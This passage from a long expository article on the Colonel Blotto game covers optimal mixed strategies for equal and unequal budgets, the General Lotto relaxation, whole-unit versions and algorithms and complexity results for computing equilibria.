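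Gross and Wagner invite the reader to check that the amounts are still uniform between 0 and 2/3. Let the amount on the first battlefield be 1/3 + t/3, so that t runs from −1 to 1. The two sides of the hexagon along which that amount is constant contribute t²/2 to the probability density of t, and the other four sides contribute (1 − t²)/2. The sum is 1/2 for every t, so all amounts in the range are equally likely.

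Gross and Wagner replace the hexagon with six copies, each a third as wide, centred on the six orderings of (5/9, 3/9, 1/9), and roll a die to choose which one to play. For any one battlefield, two of the copies cover amounts from 0 to 2/9, two cover 2/9 to 4/9 and two cover 4/9 to 2/3, so the amount is still uniform over the whole range. The player can then replace each small hexagon with six still smaller ones, and so on. Gross and Wagner call the results "snowflakes". Each new hexagon has a ninth of the area of the old one, so the total area shrinks by a third at every step. The first hexagon covers 2/3 of the triangle, the first snowflake covers 4/9, and after ten replacements about 1.2 per cent is left. The player can also replace any hexagon in a snowflake with a small hemisphere of equal weight.

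At every stage of this process, the player still chooses from a region with some area. According to Weinstein, all the classic solutions had this property. Weinstein found a solution that lies entirely on lines and is easier to describe. The construction extends to more than three battlefields.

Bichler and Ghosh's method for three battlefields also yields a solution on lines, which for equal values comes down to a random number and a coin:

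- Commit a random amount x between 0 and 2/3 to the first battlefield.
- Divide the rest so that one of the other two gets exactly 1/3 more than the other, and toss a coin to decide which.

If x is 0.2, the other two get 0.57 and 0.23. The smaller of them is uniform between 0 and 1/3 and the larger between 1/3 and 2/3, so after the coin toss each battlefield's amount is uniform between 0 and 2/3. The proof of optimality requires only this, so the player doesn't need the triangle or dome constructions. A similar method works for any odd number n of equal battlefields, with three of them sharing 3/n of the budget by this rule and the rest paired off.

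### The odds are fixed but the pattern is not

In all these solutions, the amount on each battlefield is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2/3. Gross and Wagner believed this held for every solution but could not prove it. The economist Brian Roberson proved it in 2006 for three or more equally valued battlefields.

Jayanti describes Roberson's approach as solving a system of equations, with one unknown distribution for each player on each battlefield, using techniques from the theory of all-pay auctions. In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder wins the prize but every bidder pays. Rubinstein-Salzedo and Zhu (2017), in *The Asymmetric Colonel Blotto Game*, use the same line of argument for a variant in which a player must send at least as much to each battlefield as to the one before.

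Let F(x) be the probability that the opponent commits less than x to some battlefield. Committing x there earns F(x)/n on average. Because the budget is limited, every unit also has a cost, namely what it could have earned elsewhere. Call this cost λ. The player then chooses x to make

F(x)/n − λx

as large as possible. Dividing by λ gives V·F(x) − x, where V = 1/(nλ). This is the problem of a bidder in an all-pay auction for a prize worth V, who wins with probability F(x) and pays x either way.

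Two equal bidders in such an auction have only one stable way of bidding. Neither can choose any one amount with positive probability, because the other would bid slightly more. Neither can skip a range of amounts, because a bid just above the gap would cost more than one just below it and win hardly more often. The bids must therefore fill a range that starts at zero, and every bid in the range must earn the same profit, or the bidder would drop the worse ones. A bid of zero earns nothing, so V·F(x) − x = 0 throughout the range. Then F(x) = x/V, so bids are uniform between 0 and V. The average bid is V/2, and the bids on n battlefields must use up a budget of 1, so V = 2/n. This gives λ = 1/2, the same half a unit of value per unit of budget as in the proof for unequal values.

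This argument requires the budget to hold only on average, but a Blotto player must meet it in every draw. Rubinstein-Salzedo and Zhu explain that the argument still holds when a coupling exists, because the exact budget then limits how the player may combine the amounts on different battlefields, but not the distribution of the amount on each one. With equal budgets, Gross and Wagner's polygon provides the coupling.

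In *Errata*, Roberson (2010) corrected two mistakes in the 2006 paper. Both concern games with n battlefields in which the weaker side has at most 2/n of the stronger side's budget, so the result for equal budgets stands when there are three or more battlefields. With two equal battlefields, every way of dividing the full budget is optimal, so the optimal strategy is not unique.

Therefore no finite list of allocations, however long, can be exactly optimal, because choosing from it would put positive probability on particular amounts. Lists longer than the three-plan mixture in the first section can come closer to one half without reaching it.

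The theorem fixes the probability distribution of the amount sent to each battlefield but leaves largely open how the amounts vary together. With three equal battlefields, the correlation between any two amounts is also fixed, at −1/2, because the third amount is whatever the first two leave. Optimal strategies can still differ a great deal. The hemisphere sometimes produces a nearly even split, but the coin never does, because two of its amounts always differ by 1/3. With four battlefields, the correlations can vary as well. In the square solution, the amounts on opposite sides move in exactly opposite directions and those on neighbouring sides are uncorrelated. If the player shuffles the battlefields before each draw, every pair has a correlation of −1/3.

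Someone with a long record of past games could work out which solution a player was using, but could not profit from it. The solutions are also interchangeable. If one player uses a hemisphere and the other a snowflake, each still averages half, and neither needs to know the other's choice. These results depend on the rules of the game. An opponent who could see the coin player's first commitment before making their own remaining ones would gain a great deal, because they would know the coin player's other amounts, though not which battlefield each would go to. A player who aims to win a majority of more than three battlefields must also consider the pattern of amounts across them.

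When players have equal budgets and care only about the total value they win, they therefore have no reason to prefer one solution to another. To find a reason, Weinstein studied what happens when one budget is slightly larger. The results suggest selecting the equilibria that are robust to a small difference in resources.

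## Optimal play when one side is stronger

When one player has a larger budget, the two players' optimal strategies differ. The stronger player, A, can send resources to every battlefield. The weaker player, B, has to leave some battlefields empty to have a real chance on the others, and has to choose the empty ones at random, because A could otherwise win them with very little. The effect is easiest to see with two battlefields, a case that Gross and Wagner solved for every pair of budgets.

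### Two battlefields

Suppose A has 10 units, B has 6, and there are two equally valuable battlefields. A tosses a coin to choose between (3, 7) and (7, 3). B can't beat 7 units, so it can win only by sending more than 3 units to the battlefield where A has 3. B has enough units to do that on one battlefield but not both, and because of the coin toss it picks the right one half the time. If B instead sends 3 units to each, it always ties where A has 3, which also counts as half a battlefield. B therefore averages at most half a battlefield, and A at least 1.5.

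B can hold A to an average of 1.5 battlefields by tossing a coin between (6, 0) and (0, 6). To win both, A needs more than 6 units where B's force is and at least some on the other battlefield. A can put more than 6 units on only one battlefield, so this works at most half the time. Otherwise A wins at most one battlefield. Neither player can improve on the two coin tosses, and A's expected share of the total value is 3/4.

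The same reasoning gives the general rule. Let d = 1 − b be A's surplus, and let x and y be the amounts that A and B send to the first battlefield. A spends more in total and so always wins at least one battlefield. A wins both when

x − d < y < x.

B therefore wants to choose among values of y that are at least d apart, so that no x catches more than one of them. The number of such values that fit between 0 and b is m, the whole part of 1/d. If B picks one of the m values with equal chances, A wins both battlefields with probability at most 1/m. A can secure that probability by choosing among m amounts exactly d apart, placed so that whatever y B picks, one of them lies less than d above it. In the example d is 4 units and m is 2. B chooses between 0 and 6, and A between 3 and 7. (A's 3 could be any amount between 2 and 4, with the other amount 4 units higher.) B's share of the value is

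(1 − 1/m)/2.

B's share rises in steps. It is zero while B has less than half of A's budget, 1/4 from half up to two thirds, 1/3 from there up to three quarters, and 3/8 from there up to four fifths. If A has 10 units, B does no better with 6.6 units than with 5, but 6.7 units allow a third value of y and raise B's share to 1/3.

If one battlefield is worth more than the other, the players can keep the same amounts but change the probabilities. Suppose the first is worth 2 points and the second 1, and A has 10 units against B's 6. A plays (7, 3) with probability 2/3. B sends all 6 units to the less valuable battlefield with probability 2/3, because A usually has only 3 units there. B wins an average of 2/3 of a point out of 3.

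Gross and Wagner gave only some of the optimal strategies for each game. Macdonell and Mastronardi (2015), in *Waging simple wars*, found all the equilibria of every two-battlefield game and the payoffs, which are the same in every equilibrium of a given game.

### Three or more equal battlefields

With two battlefields, whatever a player adds to one must come from the other. A third battlefield gives both sides more freedom, and B's share then rises smoothly over most budget ratios. Roberson solved the game for three or more battlefields of equal value in *The Colonel Blotto game* (2006). The solution depends on how b compares with 2/n, 1/(n − 1) and 1/n.

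When b is greater than 2/n, A plays exactly as if the budgets were equal, with an amount on each battlefield that is uniform between 0 and 2/n. B sends nothing to a given battlefield with probability 1 − b, and otherwise copies A, with an amount uniform between 0 and 2/n. B thus contests a fraction b of the battlefields on average and wins half of those, so B's share is

b/2,

and A's is 1 − b/2. In their survey, Kovenock and Roberson call B's play a "guerrilla warfare" strategy and A's "stochastic complete coverage", since A sends a positive amount to every battlefield.

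Suppose A has 100 units, B has 50, and there are ten battlefields. Then b is 0.5, well above 2/n = 0.2. A's amount on each battlefield is uniform between 0 and 20 units, which A can arrange by pairing off the battlefields, as in the previous section. B picks five battlefields at random, leaves the other five empty, and uses the equal-budget solution on the five it picked. By the coin method from the previous section, three of the five share 30 units and the other two share 20. One draw might put 4, 18 and 8 units on the first three and 13 and 7 on the pair, for a total of 50.

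Against A's strategy, y units win a battlefield with probability at most y/20, so B's 50 units win at most 50/20 = 2.5 battlefields on average, however B divides them. Against B's strategy, x units win a battlefield with probability at most 1/2 + x/40, because B sends no units there half the time. A's 100 units therefore win at most 5 + 2.5 = 7.5 of the ten battlefields on average. The two limits add up to ten, so both strategies are optimal, and when both sides use them A wins 7.5 battlefields on average and B wins 2.5.

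B could also send 5 units to every battlefield and still average 2.5 wins against A's random amounts. But if A expected this, A could send 6 units everywhere and win all ten battlefields with 40 units to spare. If B leaves five random battlefields empty and A spreads its 100 units evenly, A wastes half of them. Concentrating further doesn't help. If B puts 25 units on each of two battlefields, it wins both, but that is fewer than 2.5 because any units above 20 on one battlefield are wasted.

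In this example, B has half as many resources as its opponent and wins a quarter of the value. B would do better under the lottery rule from the first section. According to Kovenock and Roberson, Lawrence Friedman showed in 1958 that B's share is then b/(1 + b), which is a third when B has 50 units against 100. Since 1 + b is less than 2 whenever B is weaker, the lottery rule always gives the weaker side a larger share than the classic rule does.

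### When the weaker side is very weak

As b falls, B contests fewer battlefields, until at b = 2/n it contests an average of two. The average can't fall further because the largest amount B sends to a single battlefield is now its whole budget. For b between 1/(n − 1) and 2/n, B sends nothing to a given battlefield with probability 1 − 2/n and otherwise sends an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and b. The simplest way to do this is to pick two battlefields at random and send x to one and b − x to the other, with x drawn uniformly between 0 and b.

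A no longer needs more than b on any battlefield. The corrected version of Roberson's theorem gives A an optimal strategy that sends exactly b to a battlefield with probability 2/(nb) − 1, and otherwise an amount uniform between 0 and b. B's share is

2/n − 2/(n²b).

The same kind of bound proves this result. If B puts y ≤ b on a battlefield, B wins it with probability 2y(b − 1/n)/b². Since B has only b to spend, B can win no more than the formula gives. If A puts x ≤ b on a battlefield, A wins it with probability 1 − 2/n + 2x/(nb). Since A has only 1 to spend, A can win no more than the rest.

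If B has 15 units and A has 100 on ten battlefields, for example, A sends 15 units to a battlefield with probability 1/3 and otherwise sends an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 15. B wins an average of two thirds of one battlefield. The formula assumes that A wins a tie at exactly b. If the players split ties, A can get arbitrarily close to the same result by sending slightly more than b. Roberson also corrected the claim that A's marginal distributions are unique in this range. B's marginal distributions and the payoffs are unique, but A may have other optimal strategies.

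The formula fails when b < 1/(n − 1). Roberson and Kvasov point out that A then has more than n − 1 times B's budget, so it can't spend it all without either putting more than b on some battlefield or putting something on every battlefield. A no longer puts small amounts on any battlefield, and the steps of the two-battlefield game return.

Suppose A has 100 units and B has 38, with three battlefields of equal value. A can't put more than 38 units on all three (that would take over 114), so if B sends all its units to a random battlefield, it wins there at least one time in three. A can limit B to that rate by choosing two battlefields at random, sending 38.5 units to each and leaving 23 on the third. B doesn't have enough units to send more than 23 to two battlefields, so it has at most a one in three chance of winning the weakly defended one. B therefore wins a third of a battlefield on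 average, or 1/9 of the total value. The result is the same if B has any number of units between 33⅓ and 40.

Similar strategies work throughout the range between 1/n and 1/(n − 1). B picks two battlefields at random and chooses among m evenly spaced ways of dividing b between them. A holds n − 2 random battlefields with slightly more than b and spreads evenly spaced amounts over the other two. If the players split ties, B's share is

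2(m − 1)/(mn²), where m is one more than the whole part of b/(1 − (n − 1)b).

When n = 2, this is Gross and Wagner's staircase. When b ≤ 1/n, A wins every battlefield, provided that A wins ties when b = 1/n.

The table gives the results for ten equal battlefields when A has 100 units.

| B's units | Battlefields B contests, on average | Battlefields B wins, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 5 |
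| 75 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| 50 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 2 | 1 |
| 15 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 10.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10 or fewer | any | 0 |

B loses one battlefield when its force falls from 40 units to 20, and another when it falls from 20 to 10. Each unit is therefore worth the most to the weaker side when that side is just strong enough that A can't cover every battlefield.

### A budget that holds only on average

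So far the battlefields have had equal values. Unequal values are easier to study in the General Lotto game, which keeps the rules of Blotto except for the budget. A player may overspend in some draws as long as the average total stays within the budget:

E[X₁] + … + E[Xₙ] ≤ 1 and E[Y₁] + … + E[Yₙ] ≤ b.

An army can't do this, but the game has other natural interpretations. *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2015) describes two. In one, there is a single battlefield, and a player draws one amount from a distribution with a fixed average. In the other, there is a continuum of battlefields, and the budget limits the average amount per battlefield. Roger Myerson used the equal-budget version in 1993 to model campaign promises, which a later section covers.

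The solution works for any values. On battlefield i,

- A's amount is uniform between 0 and 2vᵢ;
- B's amount is 0 with probability 1 − b, and otherwise uniform between 0 and 2vᵢ.

A's average spending on battlefield i is vᵢ, and B's is b·vᵢ, so both budgets hold on average. Suppose B tries some other amount yᵢ. It beats A with probability at most yᵢ/(2vᵢ) and earns at most

vᵢ · yᵢ/(2vᵢ) = yᵢ/2.

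Since B's average total is at most b, B earns at most b/2. If A tries some other amount xᵢ, it wins for free when B is absent and earns at most

(1 − b)·vᵢ + b·xᵢ/2.

The values add up to 1 and A's average total is at most 1, so A earns at most 1 − b + b/2 = 1 − b/2. The two limits add up to 1, so both strategies are optimal. Kovenock and Roberson derive the marginal distributions with the all-pay auction argument from the previous section and show that no others are optimal.

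The Lotto payoff never falls below b/2, however weak B is. With 10 units against 100 on ten battlefields, B would still win half a battlefield on average in a Lotto game, by sending up to 20 units to a few random battlefields in some draws and none in other draws. In Blotto, B has only 10 units to send and wins nothing.

### Making the amounts add up

A Lotto strategy becomes a Blotto strategy if the player can find a coupling of its battlefield allocations whose total never exceeds the budget. The proof above then applies unchanged. Because the total equals the budget on average, it must equal the budget in every draw.

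Some distributions have no such coupling. If three amounts are each 0 or 1 with equal chances, their total averages 1.5 but can never equal 1.5. The Lotto distributions have an obvious obstacle of their own. B's amount on battlefield i runs up to 2vᵢ, and B can't send more than b, so no coupling exists unless

vᵢ ≤ b/2 for every battlefield.

In *An Algorithmic Solution to the Blotto Game using Multi-marginal Couplings*, Perchet, Rigollet and Le Gouic (2022) showed that if no battlefield is worth more than b/2, both players can couple their amounts, and the Lotto solution also solves Blotto. The key step uses existing results from probability theory on joint mixability, the property that random quantities with given distributions can have a constant sum. Earlier solutions for three or more battlefields and unequal budgets allowed different values only if at least three battlefields shared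 each value.

For n equal battlefields the condition is b ≥ 2/n, which is Roberson's first case plus its boundary. If four battlefields have values of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, B needs at least 80 units against A's 100. With 70, the Lotto solution would sometimes require B to send more units to the first battlefield than it has.

The coupling is simple when the battlefields are equal and bn is a whole number, since B can contest exactly bn of them, as in the example with ten. Otherwise B can't contest a fixed number. Bichler and Ghosh handle the general case by first deciding at random which battlefields to contest, adjusting the odds for two battlefields at a time until at most one is undecided. They then bundle the contested battlefields, leaving at most four amounts to couple. For three amounts, they draw a point on one of several line segments along which the total is constant.

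A recipe of this kind works for four equal battlefields with 100 units against 60, where bn is 2.4. B puts the battlefields in random order and leaves the last one empty. Then:

- with probability 0.6, B sends an amount x between 10 and 50, drawn uniformly, to the first, 60 − x to the second and nothing to the third;
- with probability 0.4, B draws t uniformly between 0 and 1 and sends 10t to the first, 10 + 40t to the second and 50 − 50t to the third.

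Each draw uses exactly 60 units. B leaves a given battlefield empty with probability (0.6 + 1)/4 = 0.4, which is 1 − b. Otherwise the amount B places there is uniform between 0 and 50, because the first option produces more amounts above 10 and the second produces enough smaller ones to balance them. B contests two battlefields more often than three and wins 1.2 battlefields on average.

When some battlefield is worth more than b/2, no pair of Blotto strategies has the Lotto distributions, so the equilibrium must be different. Roberson's formulas for weak opponents cover the equal-value version of this problem, and Gross and Wagner cover two battlefields. Perchet and colleagues left the other cases open. Bichler and Ghosh have since found an algorithm, described in the next section, that approximates an equilibrium for any budgets and values.

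### When the players value battlefields differently

All these results assume that a battlefield is worth the same to both players. If a port matters more to one army than to the other, the game is no longer constant-sum. Both players can then do well if each wins the battlefields that matter most to them. Kovenock and Roberson solved the General Lotto game for this case in a 2021 paper in *Economic Theory*.

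In their solution, each player weighs a battlefield's value against what the same resources could gain elsewhere. Let λ_A be the value to A of a little more budget, and λ_B the same for B. On a battlefield worth v_A to A and v_B to B, A is the keener player if v_A/λ_A is larger than v_B/λ_B. The keener player always sends something, while the other sometimes sends nothing, and does so more often when the difference in keenness is bigger. If the players agree on all the values, the two budgets determine λ_A and λ_B, and the player with more resources is keener on every battlefield. If they disagree, several pairs of λ_A and λ_B may satisfy both budgets, and each pair gives a different equilibrium.

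Kovenock and Roberson work out an example with equal budgets. The players agree about battlefields that hold a tenth of the total value. The rest fall into two halves, one worth nine times as much to A as to B and the other worth nine times as much to B as to A. This game has five equilibria, with these payoffs as shares of what each player could win:

| Equilibrium | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
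| Best for A | 0.926 | 0.538 |
| Better for A | 0.865 | 0.762 |
| Even | 0.820 | 0.820 |
| Better for B | 0.762 | 0.865 |
| Best for B | 0.538 | 0.926 |

Their formulas also give the spending behind these payoffs. In the equilibrium that is best for A, A spends about two thirds of the budget on the battlefields that B cares about and A hardly values. B has to spend about 97 per cent of the budget defending them and can barely contest anything else, so A can hold A's own favourites with few resources and keep attacking B's. In the equilibrium that is best for B, the roles are reversed. In the even equilibrium, both players mostly leave each other's favourites alone, and each spends half the budget on the battlefields they agree about, which hold a tenth of the value. If they could agree to keep their own favourites and share the rest equally, each would get 0.86, more than the 0.82 they get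 by competing.

The equilibria in this example persist under small changes to the budgets and values, even if no two battlefields then have the same ratio of values. They also carry over to Blotto, with its strict budget, if there are enough battlefields of each kind. In this example, a few hundred in total are enough.

Several equilibria with different payoffs make the game harder to play as well as to solve, because optimal strategies are not interchangeable, unlike in the constant-sum game. A's strategy from one equilibrium may not be a good response to B's strategy from another. If each player plays for the equilibrium they prefer, both commit heavy resources to battlefields they hardly value.

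## Whole troops and computed solutions

The solutions so far assume that budgets are divisible. When resources come in whole units, each player has only a finite number of allocations, so von Neumann's theorem applies directly. Ties become common, and winning a battlefield takes at least one more unit than the opponent sent there.

With few enough units, a fixed plan can be safe. Suppose the budgets are equal and there are at least three equal battlefields. If a plan puts two or more units on one battlefield, the opponent can abandon it, match the plan elsewhere, and use two of the freed units to win two other battlefields by one unit each. The opponent then wins two battlefields and loses one. A plan that never puts more than one unit on a battlefield can't be beaten. An opponent who sent nothing would lose as many battlefields as the player has units, and each unit the opponent adds improves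 that balance by at most one. So a player with no more units than battlefields can safely send them out singly, but a player with more has to randomize.

### Thirteen units in three numbers

A small puzzle shows how randomizing works with whole numbers. Each player writes down three positive whole numbers in non-decreasing order that add up to a given total. The players compare their numbers position by position, and whoever has the larger number in two positions wins. Blotto has no ordering rule, but in this puzzle the rule leaves few enough options to check by hand.

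If the total is 12, a player who writes (2, 4, 6) never loses. If it is 13, each of the 14 possible triples loses to at least one other. For example, (3, 5, 5) loses to (1, 6, 6), which loses to (3, 3, 7), which loses to (4, 4, 5), which loses to (1, 5, 7).

The remedy is to choose (3, 5, 5), (3, 3, 7) or (1, 5, 7) with equal probability. These three draw with one another. The table shows how some other replies do.

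| Reply | Against (3, 5, 5) | Against (3, 3, 7) | Against (1, 5, 7) | On average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4, 5) | draw | win | loss | even |
| (1, 6, 6) | win | loss | draw | even |
| (1, 4, 8) | loss | win | draw | even |
| (2, 3, 8) | loss | draw | win | even |
| (3, 4, 6) | draw | draw | loss | behind |
| (2, 2, 9) | loss | loss | win | behind |

The other five triples all fall behind as well, so no reply beats the mixture on average.

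### Odd and even numbers

All the numbers in that mixture are odd, and odd numbers also appear in the solutions of the ordinary game, where players can put their amounts in any order. In *Discrete Colonel Blotto and General Lotto Games*, Hart (2008) found optimal strategies for every whole-unit game with equal budgets and equal battlefields. Hart first replaced Blotto with Colonel Lotto, in which each player hands in an unordered list of amounts and chance decides which amounts meet. Shuffling the amounts before placing them has the same effect in Blotto, so the two games have the same value. Hart then solved a whole-number version of the General Lotto game and looked for lists that reproduce its solutions.

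Nine units each on three battlefields make a simple example. The player sends 1, 3 and 5 units in random order, so each battlefield gets 1, 3 or 5 with equal chances. An opponent who sends y units to a battlefield, with y between 0 and 6, wins it with a probability that exceeds the probability of losing it by

(y − 3)/3.

This is −1 for y = 0, 0 for y = 3 and 1 for y = 6, and sending more than 6 units doesn't increase it. The opponent's three amounts add up to 9, so the three differences add up to at most 0 and the opponent can't gain an advantage.

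The same calculation works for any whole-number average m per battlefield if the amounts are equally likely to be any of the odd numbers 1, 3, …, 2m − 1. It also works for the even numbers 0, 2, …, 2m. A player in the General Lotto game can use either set, but in Blotto the amounts must add up to the budget, and three even numbers can't add up to 9, nor three odd numbers to 12. The divisible game doesn't have this obstacle to coupling.

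*Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game* (Dziubiński, 2025) extended the results to unequal budgets, where odd and even budgets need different treatment. The table shows which games have known solutions when A has 105 units and there are ten equal battlefields.

| B's units | Solution |
|---|---|
| 101 to 105 | Hart |
| 20 to 100 | Dziubiński |
| 11 to 19 | no general formula |
| 10 | Dziubiński |
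| 9 or fewer | A wins everything |

With three battlefields, six further cases also lack a formula. In the smallest, A has 7 units and B has 5.

The game with 10 units shows that rounding can help the weaker side. If units were divisible, A would send 10.5 to every battlefield and B would win nothing. With whole units, A can't put 11 on all ten battlefields, because that would take 110. A's best option is to put 11 on nine of them and 6 on the tenth, choosing the tenth at random. B sends all 10 units to one random battlefield, which is the weak one a tenth of the time, so B wins 0.1 battlefields on average.

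These formulas apply only to battlefields of equal value. *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* (2024) notes that a general description of the equilibria of whole-unit games has "remained elusive". For most games with unequal values, finding even one equilibrium requires a computer.

### Trillions of allocations

The obvious way to compute an equilibrium is to list every allocation for both players, write out the table of payoffs and solve it as a linear program, a problem of maximizing a quantity subject to linear conditions. The trouble is the length of the list. If a player has N units and there are n battlefields, an allocation amounts to a row of N units with n − 1 dividers among them, so the number of allocations is

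(N + n − 1) choose (n − 1).

A player can divide 30 whole units among 20 battlefields in 18,851,684,897,584 ways. If both players have 30 units, the payoff table has about 3.6 × 10²⁶ entries.

Ahmadinejad, Dehghani and colleagues (2016), in *From Duels to Battlefields*, avoided the list by using the fact, from the first section, that average payoffs depend only on the marginal distributions. They described a strategy by the probability that it sends each possible number of units to each battlefield. With 30 units and 20 battlefields, that takes 31 × 20 = 620 numbers.

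Not every set of 620 probabilities comes from a real strategy, because the amounts must always add up to 30. Ahmadinejad and colleagues showed that a valid set must meet exponentially many conditions. They therefore used the ellipsoid method, which can solve a linear program without a full list of its conditions, as long as there is a way to find one that a proposed solution breaks. The method encloses the possible solutions in an ellipsoid and tests the centre. If the centre breaks a condition, the method discards the part of the ellipsoid that the condition rules out, encloses the rest in a smaller ellipsoid, and repeats.

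Ahmadinejad and colleagues showed that a much simpler task is enough for this. Given a price for each number of units on each battlefield, find the cheapest allocation. Let D(i, t) be the lowest cost of placing t units on the first i battlefields. Then

D(i, t) = the smallest value of D(i − 1, t − s) + (price of s units on battlefield i), over all s from 0 to t.

Filling in these values one battlefield at a time takes fewer than 10,000 additions for 30 units and 20 battlefields. The same calculation, run on the opponent's payoffs, finds the opponent's best reply. A last step turns the optimal probabilities back into a mixture of a manageable number of allocations. The method works for any whole-number budgets and any battlefield values, and for other rules about who wins a battlefield as long as one player's gain is the other's loss.

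The running time grows polynomially but is still very large. Behnezhad, Dehghani and colleagues estimated in *Faster and Simpler Algorithm for Optimal Strategies of Blotto Game* (2016) that the method takes on the order of N¹²n⁴ steps, or nearly 10²³ for N = 30 units and n = 20 battlefields. They replaced the method with one that runs on an ordinary computer.

Each allocation can be drawn as a path through a network of points. The network has one column of points for the start and one for each battlefield, and a point's height is the number of units used so far. With three units and three battlefields, the allocation (0, 1, 2) is the path through heights 0, 0, 1 and 3. A mixed strategy sends a total flow of 1 through the network, split among the paths according to their probabilities. A short list of conditions ensures that a flow is valid, meaning that it is never negative and that whatever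 enters a point between the start and the end also leaves it. Any valid flow can be turned back into a mixed strategy by removing one path at a time. The opponent's best reply is the path with the highest total payoff through a similar network, and a few more conditions describe it.

The resulting linear program has on the order of N²n variables and conditions, and Behnezhad and colleagues proved that no linear program for the problem can have fewer conditions, apart from a constant factor. On a dual-core machine with 8 GB of memory, solving the game with 30 units per player and 20 battlefields took 9 minutes and 13 seconds, and solving it with 20 units per player and 10 battlefields took under four seconds. They also compared whole-unit games with Roberson's solution for divisible troops and equal battlefields. The payoffs were very close, especially with many units per battlefield.

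The size of the program still grows with the square of the number of units. If a campaign counted a million-dollar budget in single dollars, the program would need about a trillion variables for each state.

### Who solved it first?

In February 2016, a University of Maryland press release, *Team first to solve well-known game theory scenario*, described Ahmadinejad and colleagues as the first to solve a game that had puzzled researchers for nearly a century and had lacked "a definitive solution".

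That is too strong, because Roberson had solved the divisible game for equal battlefields and any budgets ten years earlier, and Hart had solved the whole-unit game for equal budgets in 2008. Ahmadinejad and colleagues themselves call Roberson's result a breakthrough. They contributed a method for unequal values and whole units. In the journal version of *Fast and Simple Solutions of Blotto Games*, Behnezhad and colleagues more accurately call this method the first polynomial-time algorithm. An algorithm gives the answer for one set of budgets and values at a time, while Roberson's formula shows how the weaker side's share changes with its budget.

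The press release also described a different game from the one the algorithm solves. In its version, the player who wins the most battlefields wins the game. The algorithm maximizes total value and depends on adding up payoffs one battlefield at a time, which isn't possible under a majority rule.

### Why a fine grid is not enough

Bichler and Ghosh showed in November 2026 that cutting the budgets into very small units and running the whole-unit algorithm can fail to solve the divisible game, however small the units are.

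Their example has two equal battlefields, and B has two thirds of A's budget. Suppose the grid gives A 30 units and B 20. The whole-unit game then has this equilibrium:

- B plays (0, 20), (10, 10) or (20, 0) with equal chances.
- A plays (9, 21) with probability 1/3, (11, 19) with probability 1/6, (20, 10) with probability 1/3 and (21, 9) with probability 1/6.

B gets 1/3 of the total value and can't do better with whole units. For example, if B plays (9, 11), it ties the first battlefield against (9, 21), loses both against (11, 19), and wins the second against A's other two allocations, so its average share is again 1/3.

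Now suppose B splits a unit and plays (9.5, 10.5). B beats A's 9 on the first battlefield, and beats both 10 and 9 on the second. It wins one battlefield against every allocation except (11, 19), so its share is ½ × 5/6 = 5/12, which is 1/12 of the total value more than before. With 3,000 units against 2,000 and the corresponding strategies, B also gains 1/12 by playing (999.5, 1,000.5). The gain stays the same because A's strategy puts large probabilities on exact amounts, which B can beat by any margin, however small.

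The grid gives the correct value of the game, since B's share in the divisible game is also 1/3. It also includes a safe strategy for A, playing (5, 25), (15, 15) or (25, 5) with equal chances. But both of A's strategies are optimal in the whole-unit game, so an algorithm may return the bad one.

Bichler and Ghosh's own method avoids the problem. For any budgets, and any battlefield values that the two players share, it finds strategies such that neither player can gain more than a chosen fraction ε of the total value by switching to another strategy, even one that splits units. It therefore covers games that the Lotto solution can't, such as 70 units against 100 on battlefields worth 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

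Bichler and Ghosh take a nearly optimal strategy and round each amount down to one of roughly 1/ε levels, spaced by probability rather than size so that each level is equally likely. Rounding down keeps the strategy within budget and raises the opponent's chance of winning any battlefield by only about ε. The nearly optimal strategy is unknown at the start, but they prove that the algorithm can describe in advance a finite set of amounts that always contains good enough levels.

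They also count the opponent's options differently. Against a finite set of amounts, all that matters about a reply is which amounts it ties and which it just beats. The opponent can beat any combination of amounts that adds up to less than the opponent's budget. In the example, B has 20 units and can beat both 9 and 10, which add up to 19. On the grid, B would need 10 + 11 = 21 units to beat both.

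The algorithm then runs many rounds, choosing an allocation within the budget each time and gradually shifting probability towards the amounts that do well. The final strategy is to pick one of the chosen allocations at random. Bichler and Ghosh, who used ChatGPT to help improve the running time, give a bound that is polynomial in the size of the problem and in 1/ε. But the work grows quickly as ε shrinks. For ten battlefields and an error of 1 per cent, the main term of the bound is about a trillion operations, before constant and logarithmic factors.

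### More players and different values

All these algorithms need two players whose payoffs add up to a constant. Each player can then separately find the strategy that does best in their own worst case, and the two strategies form an equilibrium. This method fails when players value battlefields differently or when there are more than two players.

Ahmadinejad and colleagues pointed out that a Blotto game with two battlefields can reproduce any two-player game if the payoffs on each battlefield can depend in any way on the numbers sent there and needn't add up to a constant. A player with 9 units, for example, has ten ways to split them between the battlefields, and these can stand for ten options in the other game. Finding an equilibrium is then as hard as it is for two-player games in general, which is PPAD-complete.

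PPAD is a class of problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. A typical example is finding another path end in a huge network of separate paths when one end is known. Another end must exist, but the path may be extremely long, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for solving it would give fast methods for every problem in the class. Every whole-unit game has an equilibrium, and PPAD-hardness concerns only the worst cases, so many particular games may still be easy to solve.

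In September 2026, Bichler and Ghosh proved in *The Complexity of Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Games with Player-Specific Values* that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard when many players each have their own battlefield values, even if every player has only three units. The result also covers approximate equilibria, with a permitted error that shrinks as the number of players grows. The difficulty comes from the way the players' choices depend on one another, not from the number of allocations, which is only 220 for a player with three units and ten battlefields. If each player has one unit, finding an equilibrium is easy, because a player only has to pick a battlefield and consider how many others will pick it. The case of two units is open.

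Pollatos and Kontogiannis (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games*, showed that finding an equilibrium is hard even with five players when those who tie for the most units split the value equally, though the players in their proof may have many units. If each tied player gets the full value instead, an exact equilibrium in fixed plans is easy to find for any budgets. They also studied two players under looser rules, in which a battlefield's payoff rises in steps with a player's own units and falls in steps with the opponent's. If the two players' payoffs don't add up to a constant, the problem is PPAD-hard even with two battlefields and four payoff levels on each.

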